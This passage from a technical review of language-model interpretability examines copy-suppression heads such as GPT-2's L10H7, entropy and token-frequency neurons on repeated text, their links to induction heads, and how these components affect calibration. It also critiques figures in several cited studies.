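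For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. The result also holds approximately on real text, where the residual stream at a source position contains information about other tokens too. When the head's attention from one position to another was above 10%, the source token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

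The main exceptions are function words. The head barely suppresses "of", "the", "to" or "in" when it attends to them, so in "All's fair in love and" it could attend to "in" without much effect on that word's logit. Most of the other exceptions the researchers sampled weren't nouns either, such as "utterly", "plainly" and "obtaining".

The head also suppresses related forms of a word. In 42% of the pairs from real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed one. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token differed from the source only in its capitalization, a leading space, its ending or how the tokenizer had split it. For instance, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so a head that suppressed only exact copies would also suppress them slightly. McDougall and colleagues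 consider the average cosine similarity in these cases, 0.52, too low for this to be the whole explanation. They suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression, but their rules cover only forms of the same word, so these results don't imply that the head suppresses synonyms, such as "affection" after "love".

### Where the head attends

The other prediction is that L10H7 attends to whichever token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues tested this by pretending that the residual stream at the destination contained nothing but a prediction of token $k$, and calculating how strongly the head would then attend to each token $t$:

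$$Q_{kt} = u_k^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,e_t$$

Row $k$ of this matrix ranks all the tokens that the head might attend to. In the row for "love", the entry for "love" should be the largest. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

The test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the head merely attends to earlier copies of the current token. Such a head could also pass, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes the vector for predicting "love" closely resemble the vector for having just read "love". At the position of "and", this head would attend to an earlier "and", whereas a copy-suppressing head would attend to "love".

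To test whether L10H7 responds to predicted tokens or to the current token, the researchers replaced $u_k$ with $e_k$, so that the destination contained the current token instead of a predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower. Heads that detect duplicates of the current token matched $e_k$ better than $u_k$. L10H7 therefore responds mainly to predictions.

### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

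Both matrices fit the account in an idealized setting, but this doesn't show how much of what the head does on real text is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues measured that by deleting everything else the head does and comparing the outputs.

They restricted the head in two ways. First, they kept only its contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model, according to the logit lens, was most likely to predict next, and replaced the rest with averages. Second, they cut down each remaining contribution $r_{DS} = A_{DS}W_{OV}x_S$ to the part that lowers the logit of its own source token:

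$$r_{DS}^{\text{kept}} = \min\bigl(0,\; r_{DS}\cdot \hat u_S\bigr)\,\hat u_S$$

Here $\hat u_S$ is the unembedding vector of the source token, scaled to length one. At "and", the head could still lower "love" after attending to it, but it could no longer raise "war" directly or lower an unrelated word.

They then compared the model's output $\pi$ with the output $\pi_{\text{CS}}$ under this restriction and with the output $\pi_{\text{MA}}$ after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

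$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{CS}})}}{\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{MA}})}}$$

The bars denote averages over text. If removing the head's direct effect changed the output by 0.100 on average and the restriction changed it by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The actual figure for L10H7 was 76.9%. Restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so the output restriction discards more. Some of that loss probably comes from related word forms, because the formula keeps only the effect along the exact source token's vector. On the 1% of tokens where ablating the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

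But 0% isn't a fair baseline, because the same ablations preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scored highest. The result also depends on the measure. When KL divergence was replaced with the average change in loss, copy suppression explained 82%, but with the average absolute change it explained only 45%. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head raises a correct token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss on that token falls by 0.69, but the divergence barely changes. McDougall and colleagues think this explains part of the discrepancy.

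### The unexplained part of the query

The 76.9% figure doesn't show that predictions alone determine where L10H7 attends. The restriction used predictions to choose which source tokens to keep, but left the head's attention to those tokens at its original strength. If something else in the residual stream also drives that attention and tends to occur with confident predictions, its effect would still be present in the restricted head's attention.

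McDougall and colleagues therefore tried to rebuild the attention pattern from the predictions. To compute the attention from "and" to "love", they kept only the part of the residual stream at "and" that pointed along the unembedding vector of "love", and did the same for every other token in the context. They left the head's output untouched. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect.

The rebuilt head attended too little to names. The intact head attended most to a capitalized word nine times as often as the rebuilt one did. The researchers then let each calculation include related word forms and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. On text not used for fitting, this version preserved 61%. Because the adjustments involve about 100,000 fitted numbers, they show that token identity helps predict where the head attends, but not how the head uses it. In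 57 of 6,000 cases, the output still differed substantially from the original, and in 39 of those the intact head had attended most to a capitalized word.

It is not known what the other part of the query represents, but the name task gives some information about where it comes from. The name mover heads add a vector that points partly along the unembedding of "Mary" and partly in other directions. Both parts increase L10H7's attention to "Mary", and the part in other directions contributes slightly more. When L10H7 relied heavily on the unembedding direction in web text, it also relied heavily on the other directions. McDougall and colleagues infer that the head probably isn't performing a second, unrelated task. It seems to receive a richer signal that a token is about to be copied than the logit lens can show.

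### Why removing a copier switches off its suppressor

Copy suppression also helps explain why the logit difference in the name task fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, even though those heads supply most of the support for "Mary". Compensation of this kind within a single run of the model is called self-repair.

L10H7 responds to a prediction that earlier heads have made. If researchers remove the heads that promote "Mary", the prediction weakens, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and stops lowering its logit. The logit loses a negative contribution as well as a positive one, and therefore falls less than expected. Similarly, if researchers removed whatever makes GPT-2 predict "love" after "All's fair in love and", L10H7 would have no prediction to suppress.

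An invented example shows how this affects the logit difference.

| Component | Contribution with the copier | Contribution without the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 3.0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The copier contributes 3.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.5. Of the missing 2.5, the suppressor accounts for 1.0, or 40%, and a backup head accounts for the rest. McDougall and colleagues calculated the same share for GPT-2 Small. If component $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is

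$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the ablated heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%.

To confirm that the name movers control these two heads, the researchers replaced only the input the heads received from the name movers with activations from sentences that used random names. L10H7 then attended to "Mary" only slightly more than to the first "John" (a difference of 0.08), and for L11H10 the difference was almost zero.

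Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which copy names themselves but attend less to a name when the name movers are already promoting it. Without the name movers, they attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to compensate like this. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for copy suppression.

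Anti-copying heads can also compensate for one another. If L10H7 has already lowered the logit of "love", L11H10 tends to attend to it less. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction of "love" intact, so L11H10 suppresses it more strongly. Ablating only one of the two heads therefore underestimates how much copy suppression affects the model.

### Does the head single out false statements?

L10H7 can appear to check facts if the token it suppresses happens to be false. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility, which Ortu and colleagues had suggested earlier. Each prompt contains a false statement, followed by the same sentence without its last word. For example, after the statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, the model can complete the repeated sentence by either copying "Indonesian" or recalling "English".

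On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer only 412 times. The researchers then multiplied the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 paid to the false answer. A factor of 5 raised the number of true answers to 5,032, and a factor of 10 raised it to 5,274. A factor of 100 disrupted the model so much that it gave only 70 true answers. When the researchers multiplied the attention of random heads in the same layers by up to 10, the model still mostly repeated the false answer.

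Next, the researchers replaced the false statements with true ones. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. But the share of true answers fell steadily, to below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. Strengthening three similar heads in Pythia 6.9B by a factor of 10 also reduced the share to below 70%, and the model mostly produced words like "the" or "also" instead. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

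The experiment refutes complete selectivity more convincingly than partial selectivity. A head's output weights suppress the tokens it attends to, so multiplying its attention to a token guarantees more suppression of that token, as long as the head attends to it at all. Any preference for false statements would show up in how much attention the unmodified heads pay to true and false answers. Multiplying attention by 10 may also push a head well beyond its normal range.

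Another result makes it unlikely that the GPT-2 heads help the model recall facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With the heads strengthened by a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts. For the rest, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Suppressing the false answer mainly helped when the model could copy the true one from the prompt. The gap was much smaller in Pythia 6.9B, which seems to recall more of the facts.

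The heads' influence also depended on the type of answer, such as a place or a language. In GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer in every category, though to varying degrees. In Pythia 6.9B, some heads changed direction between categories. L24H5 promoted the false answer for places and the true answer for languages, so its average effect was close to zero, and a study that looked only at averages would have missed it.

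### Anti-copying heads in other models

Only L10H7 has gone through all the tests that McDougall and colleagues applied to it. They repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that passed most clearly were among the three heads that most strongly suppressed the right answer in the name task. They found only weaker examples in Pythia, but these show that a model can develop such heads even with separate matrices for embedding and unembedding tokens.

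Whether an anti-copying head helps or hurts in the name task depends on which name it attends to. L10H7 attends to "Mary", the right answer, and hurts the model by lowering that name's logit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but this head appears to demote the repeated name and so helps the model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that copy suppression heads also help in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They suggest that both names are already likely when the heads act, and that the heads then lower the one that occurs more often. However, when they traced how the models solved the task over training, they considered only heads whose removal made performance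 worse, which would have excluded a head like L10H7.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements in Pythia. In each of three models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the right name.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit | Drop in logit difference without the head |
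|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

Even without these heads, the models preferred the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases, so other components must contribute too.

Dahiya and Blondin also tracked the heads through training. Early on, all three models preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M preferred the correct name only 32% of the time, although its general predictions were improving. A set of copying heads was already promoting the repeated name by then, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80. L8H9, the head that later became a suppressor, gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention at step 2,000. By step 3,000 it gave 85%, and the model had begun to prefer the correct name more often.

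To test whether this head's changes during training mattered, the researchers put its fully trained weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, the eventual suppressor also had almost no effect early in training and a large one at the end. It was a different head in each run, so researchers have to find these heads by their behaviour rather than their position in the network.

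The Pythia heads may not do the same thing as L10H7. Wang and colleagues described another kind of head in GPT-2 Small that attends to the second mention of the repeated name. It lowers the name's logit indirectly, by making the name mover heads attend less to that name. Dahiya and Blondin's ablations measure direct and indirect effects together, but the large direct effects in the table suggest that much of the suppression is direct, at least in the 160M and 1B models.

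It is also unclear why L8H9 attends to the repeated name. It could do so because earlier layers predict the name, as copy suppression requires, or because the name is a repeat. Repetition can't be the trigger for L10H7 in "All's fair in love and", since "love" occurs only once before the head acts. In the name task, however, earlier layers may predict the repeated name, so either explanation is possible. Applying the attention test to L8H9, or changing what the earlier layers predict without changing the text, would distinguish between these explanations.

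## How the three kinds of component behave on repeated text

When a passage repeats, a language model can predict most of the second occurrence by copying, and its confidence rises sharply. This makes repeated text useful for comparing the components that regulate confidence. Entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons and anti-copying heads can all lower the probability of a copied token, but they change the probabilities of the other tokens in different ways.

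### Three changes to the same prediction

Suppose a model is about to copy token A, and it gives tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron might multiply all three logits by 0.8. A token-frequency neuron might add 0.1 times the frequency direction, which raises C's logit by 0.46 relative to the other two if C is 100 times as common as either A or B. An anti-copying head might subtract 2.5 from A's logit.

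| Change | A (copied) | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| Scaling by 0.8 | 0.805 | 0.162 | 0.033 | 0.58 |
| Frequency tilt of 0.1 | 0.859 | 0.116 | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Subtracting 2.5 from A | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.88 |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table compares their shapes and not their strengths.

Scaling moves probability from A to both alternatives. A suitable factor could bring A's probability anywhere between 0.867 and one third. This can correct general overconfidence but not a wrong copy, because A remains the most likely token however flat the distribution becomes.

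The frequency tilt helps only C. A and B are equally common, so the odds between them stay at 7.4 to 1. A tilt can correct a model that gives common tokens too little probability (or too much, if the sign is reversed), but it can't change the odds between a mistaken copy and an equally common alternative.

Subtracting 2.5 from A's logit puts B first, so an anti-copying head can correct a wrong copy. But the subtraction leaves the odds between B and C at 7.4 to 1, so the head can't correct mistakes among the alternatives. It also can't correct overconfidence in a token that doesn't occur in the context.

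Suppression also raises the loss when the copied token is correct, by 0.91 for the subtraction if A comes next. The subtraction lowers the loss by 1.59 if B or C comes next, so it lowers the average loss only if A comes next less than about 64% of the time. For scaling by 0.8, the limit calculated earlier was about 83%. A weaker subtraction would lower the average loss over a wider range of frequencies. If A's true probability were 80%, subtracting 0.49 would bring the model's prediction to 80%.

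All three changes raise the entropy in this example, but only scaling down always does so. If a component adds a small amount $\alpha$ of some pattern $d$ to the logits, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=0} = -\sum_k q_k\,(d_k - \bar d)\,\log q_k, \qquad \bar d = \sum_k q_k d_k$$

The entropy rises if the change tends to lower the logits of the more likely tokens relative to the others. Shrinking the logits always raises the entropy, unless the distribution is already uniform. Suppressing a copied token raises it only if that token is one of the more likely ones. If B were the copied token, subtracting 2.5 from its logit would reduce the entropy from 0.44 to 0.15. An anti-copying head can therefore make a model more confident, and so can a token-frequency neuron.

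### Entropy neurons during a repeat

Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens from C4, repeated each one once, and ran GPT-2 Small on the resulting 200 tokens. They used 100 inputs according to the main text and 500 according to an appendix. Both loss and entropy fell considerably during the second copy. Average activation changed substantially in four of the six selected entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910). In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most.

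The researchers then clipped the neurons during the second copy, using each neuron's average from the first copy as the limit. Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the prediction much flatter. But clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons make the model more confident during a repeat. The reported results are for individual neurons, not for the group's combined effect.

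The 70% figure is a peak value, and it is a share of an entropy that copying has already made small. The second copy in this experiment is exact, so the copied token is always correct, and the neuron raises the loss by flattening the prediction wherever the model ranks that token first. In ordinary text the copied token can be wrong, and a flatter prediction can then reduce the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested 1,000 C4 texts in which a six-token phrase naturally occurs more than once. Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy on these texts by up to 20%. The neuron's activation also rose less than in the artificial repeats. A repeated six-token phrase is weaker evidence of further repetition than a long repeated passage, so the model probably had less confidence for the neuron to counteract.

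Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat and then becomes less active. In the natural examples, the repeated phrase was so short that the neuron stayed active throughout. It raises the entropy in both artificial and natural repeats. Lower confidence makes sense early in a repeat. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, the next word may well be another name. After twenty matching tokens, a different continuation is much less likely.

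### How induction heads reach the entropy neurons

Induction heads produce much of the model's confidence on repeated text, but Stolfo and colleagues found that these heads also activate neurons that reduce it. They tested L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, the three heads in GPT-2 Small with the highest prefix-matching scores. They switched heads off by forcing them to attend to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. As controls, they switched off heads in the same two layers that also usually attend to the first token but don't respond to repeated sequences.

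Switching off induction head L5H1 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 during the second copy from roughly 9 to roughly 4. Switching off either of the other induction heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level during the first copy. Switching off L5H1 had a similar effect on neurons 11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910, while the controls had little effect.

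Head L5H1 raises the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few repeated tokens and lowers it afterwards. Earlier work had found that L5H1 specializes in long repeated sequences, which may explain why the neuron responds only at the start of the repetition. Induction heads had a significant effect on five of the six entropy neurons.

An induction head could affect these neurons by promoting a particular token, or by adding a general signal that copying is under way. To separate the two, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the second copies, which removes information about which token to copy and keeps whatever the outputs have in common. Averaging L5H1's output lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8. The average output preserved around four fifths of the activation lost when the head was switched off.

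But the general signal isn't enough by itself. Adding the same average output during the first copy, when nothing had yet repeated, barely activated the neurons. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later components may need a second signal, perhaps from heads that detect duplicate tokens.

The signal from the induction heads also seems to reach the neurons indirectly. The researchers replaced the first 100 tokens with an unrelated passage, so that the last 100 were no longer a repeat, and compared how much each earlier component contributed directly to each neuron's input. The induction heads made a strong direct contribution to 11.2870. For the other five neurons, the strong contributions came from head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. The induction heads' direct contribution often lowered the neuron's activation, even though switching the heads off also lowered it. Components between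 the heads and the neuron must therefore reverse the effect, but the experiment doesn't identify the whole path.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the same link in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system adds documents to a model's prompt to help it answer. They used models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. On correct answers during which induction heads were especially active, ablating the five strongest induction heads raised both the loss and the entropy more than ablating five random heads did. So overall, the heads still make the model more confident.

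The same ablation reduced the activity of entropy neurons in all three models tested, while ablating random heads had almost no effect on it. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that induction heads raise confidence but partly offset the increase by activating entropy neurons. The ablations give causal evidence that induction heads activate entropy neurons and that these neurons raise entropy, but the researchers don't measure how much of the heads' effect on entropy passes through the neurons. They also selected the neurons by LogitVar alone, so some of them may not act through normalization.

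One practical proposal is to give a model's entropy less weight as a warning of hallucination when its induction heads are active. In summaries by Mistral 7B, the probability that a hallucinated answer scored higher than a sound one was 0.73 with this method, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. In short conversational answers by the same model, it was 0.82, slightly below the 0.83 for average entropy. These results are weak evidence about the role of entropy neurons. Inactive induction heads are themselves a sign of hallucination, so multiplying that signal by entropy could improve detection even if entropy neurons played no part.

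### A token-frequency neuron that changes direction

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the 100-token experiment with six token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Four of them became substantially more active during the second copy. Clipping three of these, 23.417, 23.3412 and 23.87, raised the entropy significantly compared with clipping random neurons, so all three normally make the model more confident during a repeat.

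Neuron 23.417 lowers the entropy during a repeat, whereas it raises the entropy on ordinary text. Its effect on the loss also reverses. During a repeat, clipping it raised the loss somewhat on tokens the model predicted well and lowered the loss by a larger amount on tokens the model predicted badly. On ordinary text, removing the neuron lowered the loss on correct predictions. The paper describes the contrast with the entropy neuron 11.2378 but doesn't reconcile the two results for 23.417.

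The entropy formula suggests an explanation. Neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens, so it should flatten a prediction when the leading candidate is common and sharpen it when the leading candidate is rare. In the example with A, B and C, reversing the frequency tilt lowers the entropy from 0.44 to 0.42 if C is the common token, but raises it to 0.57 if A is. The results on ordinary text covered only correct predictions, many of which were probably common words. In a repeated passage, the model can also be confident about rare names and technical terms. If this explanation is right, sorting the tokens in both experiments by frequency should show that the neuron has the same effect on equally common tokens in both kinds of text.

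The behaviour of 23.417 during repeats also makes it hard to describe as a neuron that lowers confidence in general. Judging by its weights, it consistently suppresses common tokens.

### Prompts that contradict what a model knows

Copying matters more when the repeated statement is false. Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", and classified each answer as copied ("Japanese"), from memory (the answer the model gave without the false statement) or undefined (anything else). An undefined answer can be correct. When the prompt placed the capital city of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the actual county seat, which counted as undefined because the model's answer from memory had been "Oregon".

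The researchers mean-ablated each model's selected entropy neurons together and compared the results with those for 100 random groups of the same size. In Phi-1.5 they ablated 12 neurons, or 1.5 per thousand of the neurons in the last layer. An appendix gives this proportion correctly, but the main text incorrectly gives it as 1.5%.

| Model | Undefined answers that became copied | Answers from memory that became copied | All answers that changed category |
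|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (control 0.3%) | 0.4% (control 0.2%) | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (control 0.2%) | 0.5% (control 0.9%) | 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (control 0.4%) | 0.0% (control 1.2%) | 0.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0% (control 0.7%) | 0.0% (control 0.3%) | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% (control 0.3%) | 2.2% (control 0.6%) | 0.5% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect on undefined answers supports this in four of the five models, but it is small. The evidence that the neurons protect what a model remembers is much weaker. In Phi-1.5, ablating them turned only 0.4% of answers recalled from memory into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia, ablating them caused this change less often than ablating random neurons. Mistral shows the opposite pattern to the other models. According to the paper's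 conclusion, the overall effect is in the top 1% of the control distribution for different models, but in its figures Mistral is at the 91st percentile and Pythia at the 92.5th.

The results also depend on what replaces the neurons' activations. In GPT-2, replacing each neuron's activation with its mean changed 0.3% of answers, while using its most common value changed 93.8%. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to unusually high values changed 99.5% of answers. Such large changes probably reflect disruption to the model more than the neurons' normal role.

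A more basic problem is that the study always takes the model's top-ranked token as its answer. A neuron that acted only by rescaling the logits could not change that token. The switched answers therefore come from side effects, and the study does not measure the change in confidence that defines these neurons. One possible side effect is a small direct change in the logit differences between the leading candidates, like the one Xu found for the smallest singular directions.

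Another possible explanation is LayerNorm's learned shift $\beta$, which the model adds after the division. The shift has more influence when the other contributions to the logits shrink, and in GPT-2 it favours common tokens. Removing the entropy neurons could therefore help a copied word overtake a common but uninformative one. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B shows the largest effect on undefined answers and its RMSNorm has no such shift. Measuring the probability of the copied answer, and not only whether it ranked first, would be more informative.

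Anti-copying heads matter more on this kind of prompt, as expected from the three-token example. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the false-statement prompts that Campregher and colleagues later reused. In GPT-2 Small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the attention heads' push towards the true answer, by lowering the logit of the copied answer rather than raising that of the true one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicated this finding on GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B.

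The effect of strengthening anti-copying heads also depends on how closely the wording repeats. Campregher and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the false statement and the unfinished sentence had either the same structure or different ones. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 increased the number of true answers in both cases, but the largest increases came when the structures differed. A likely reason is that an exact repeat gives induction heads a longer match to continue, so the anti-copying heads have more copying to counteract.

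Strengthening these heads fivefold raised GPT-2's rate of true answers from 4% to about 50%, whereas ablating the entropy neurons changed the category of only 0.3% of answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differ and one intervention amplifies a component while the other removes it. But the gap fits the difference in mechanism, since subtracting from one token's logit can change which token ranks first, while rescaling all the logits keeps them in the same order.

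### Do the heads and the neurons affect each other?

No study seems to have tested how anti-copying heads and entropy neurons affect each other. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) came closest in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 Small on 225 prompts that asked for the capitals of countries. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 mainly lowered the probability of the country named in the prompt, not the probability of its capital. Something else in the last layer lowered the probability of the capital.

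Lv and colleagues traced this to two effects. Most heads in the last layer attended to the first token and added frequent tokens such as "and" to the prediction, and the MLP pushed the prediction towards an average of the vocabulary weighted by frequency. Counteracting both effects raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%. The same prompts therefore produced both targeted suppression and a general pull towards common tokens. But the researchers treated the MLP as a whole and subtracted the same push for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons, which regulate confidence through their context-dependent activity.

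The order in which the network runs its components limits how they could interact. In each layer of GPT-2, the attention heads run before the MLP. L10H7 is one layer before the entropy neurons and L11H10 is in the same layer, so both heads can influence the neurons. The neurons can't influence the heads, because no head receives the output of the last MLP, even at later positions in the text. The Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only heads in earlier layers could influence their last-layer neurons.

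Suppression therefore comes first, and the entropy neurons could respond to whatever confidence remains. If they do, removing L10H7 should make the model more confident in the copied token and the entropy neurons more active, which would hide part of the head's effect. If they respond mainly to the general signal from L5H1, removing L10H7 should hardly change their activity. The existing evidence slightly supports the second possibility, since Stolfo and colleagues don't name L10H7 or L11H10 among the strong direct contributors to the neurons' activation. L10H7 also acts mostly on the logits directly, and McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss, so only a small part of the effect could pass through entropy neurons.

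The effects would still combine even if the heads never changed the neurons' activations, because the final normalization rescales everything in the residual stream. Suppose a head subtracts 2.5 from A's logit and an entropy neuron then causes all the logits to be multiplied by 0.8. The logits become 1.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities 0.36, 0.53 and 0.11. The rescaling reduces the head's subtraction from 2.5 to 2.0. Normalization can also hide part of a head's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating a head can change the scale enough to partly offset the lost effect, and illustrated this with a head in Pythia 160M.

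Researchers could test this directly on the repeated passages from GPT-2 Small by ablating heads L10H7 and L11H10, neuron 11.2378, or all three, and recording the neuron's activation and the probability of the copied token. Repeating the test with the normalization scale fixed would distinguish a change in the neuron's input from the rescaling that all the components share.

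## How to test whether anti-copying heads correct overconfidence

The claim that an anti-copying head corrects overconfidence can mean either that the trained model is better calibrated with the head than without it, or that training produced the head because the model was overconfident. McDougall and colleagues point out that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it helps the finished model. For example, L10H7 also suppresses related word forms, and this behaviour may have developed after the head had formed for some other reason.

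### L10H7's effect on confidence

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on entropy in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the head's output from the final logits and comparing the entropy before and after. Most heads lower the entropy, as one might expect, since the network has to concentrate probability on a few likely tokens. L10H7 is the most prominent exception, and two other anti-copying heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also raise the entropy noticeably.

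Higher entropy isn't always better calibration, so they also built an overconfidence score. It starts from a calibration curve $c(p)$, which shows how often predictions with a stated probability $p$ come true. For a perfectly calibrated model, $c(p) = p$. The score compares the model's deviation from this line with the deviation $o(p)$ of a perfectly overconfident model, which is always certain. A formula that fits their description is

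$$S = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(c(p) - p\bigr)\,o(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 o(p)^2\,dp}$$

This gives 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for perfect overconfidence. Suppose the overconfident model's curve is a flat line at 0.5, so that $o(p) = 0.5 - p$. Another model then scores 0.2 if its curve is a straight line on which 90% predictions come true 82% of the time and 10% predictions come true 18% of the time. A model that errs in the opposite direction gets a negative score.

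Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), this score distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but deviations can cancel. If a model made only 90% and 10% predictions, and these came true 85% and 5% of the time, the two deviations would sum to zero. The formula also weights every probability level equally, however few predictions the model makes there, whereas ECE weights each bin by its size.

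The researchers removed each head's direct effect and recalculated the score. L10H7 again stood out, this time for lowering overconfidence. L11H10 and L8H10 also lowered it, while most other heads raised it.

The paper contradicts this result at one point, where it says that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the head lowers overconfidence, removing it must raise the score. The sentence is probably a slip, because the rest of the discussion treats the head as reducing overconfidence. Perhaps the model is overconfident without the head and underconfident with it. In that case L10H7 overcorrects, and it improves calibration only if the score is closer to zero with the head than without it. A small effect could change the sign, because GPT-2 models are close to calibrated overall (GPT-2 Medium has an ECE of about 0.02).

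### How often the head helps

L10H7 worsens almost as many of GPT-2 Small's predictions on web text as it improves, but it lowers the average loss because some of the improvements are large. Hedging would produce this pattern, because lowering a copied token's probability raises the loss slightly when the copy is right and reduces it by more when the copy is wrong.

Harming some predictions and helping others isn't enough to identify a head that corrects overconfidence, because other late heads do the same. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in layers 9 to 11 directly harm more than a quarter of predictions. L8H10 and L9H5 harm more than half, although both lower the average loss.

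The size of L10H7's average benefit is unclear. According to a footnote, removing the head's direct effect raises the loss by more than 0.05, but the axis on the paper's chart of this ablation runs only from about 3.03 to 3.044, so the footnote may be missing a zero.

It is also unclear what the head does on the many tokens where it has little effect. Copy suppression explains 73.3% of the absolute change in loss in the percentile of tokens where the head has the largest effect, compared with 45% across all tokens.

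### Why better overall calibration is weak evidence

Training adjusts all the parts of a network together, so removing one part can cause an error that the part didn't develop to correct. Suppose a head always subtracts 1 from the logit of any token already in the context, for reasons unrelated to confidence. The copying heads could learn to compensate by adding an extra 1 to that logit. A copied token that comes next 70% of the time would then still get a probability of 0.70. If a researcher removed the suppressing head, the probability would rise to 0.86 and the model would be overconfident.

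The same reasoning applies to the heads that raise the overconfidence score. Removing a strong copying head from a calibrated model could make it underconfident, but that wouldn't show that copying heads exist to correct underconfidence.

Calibration can also improve overall while getting worse in some contexts. Suppose a model gives copied tokens a probability of 0.90 in two equally common situations. The copied token comes next 98% of the time in exact repeats and 62% of the time in new sentences that mention an earlier name. The average is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points overall.

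Adding a head that subtracts 0.81 from the copied token's logit in both situations lowers the token's probability to 0.80, which matches the average, and reduces the average loss from 0.54 to 0.50. But in exact repeats, where the model was already underconfident by 8 points, it becomes underconfident by 18. The head improves overall calibration without responding to whether the model is overconfident in a particular context.

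### Three theories of why the heads form

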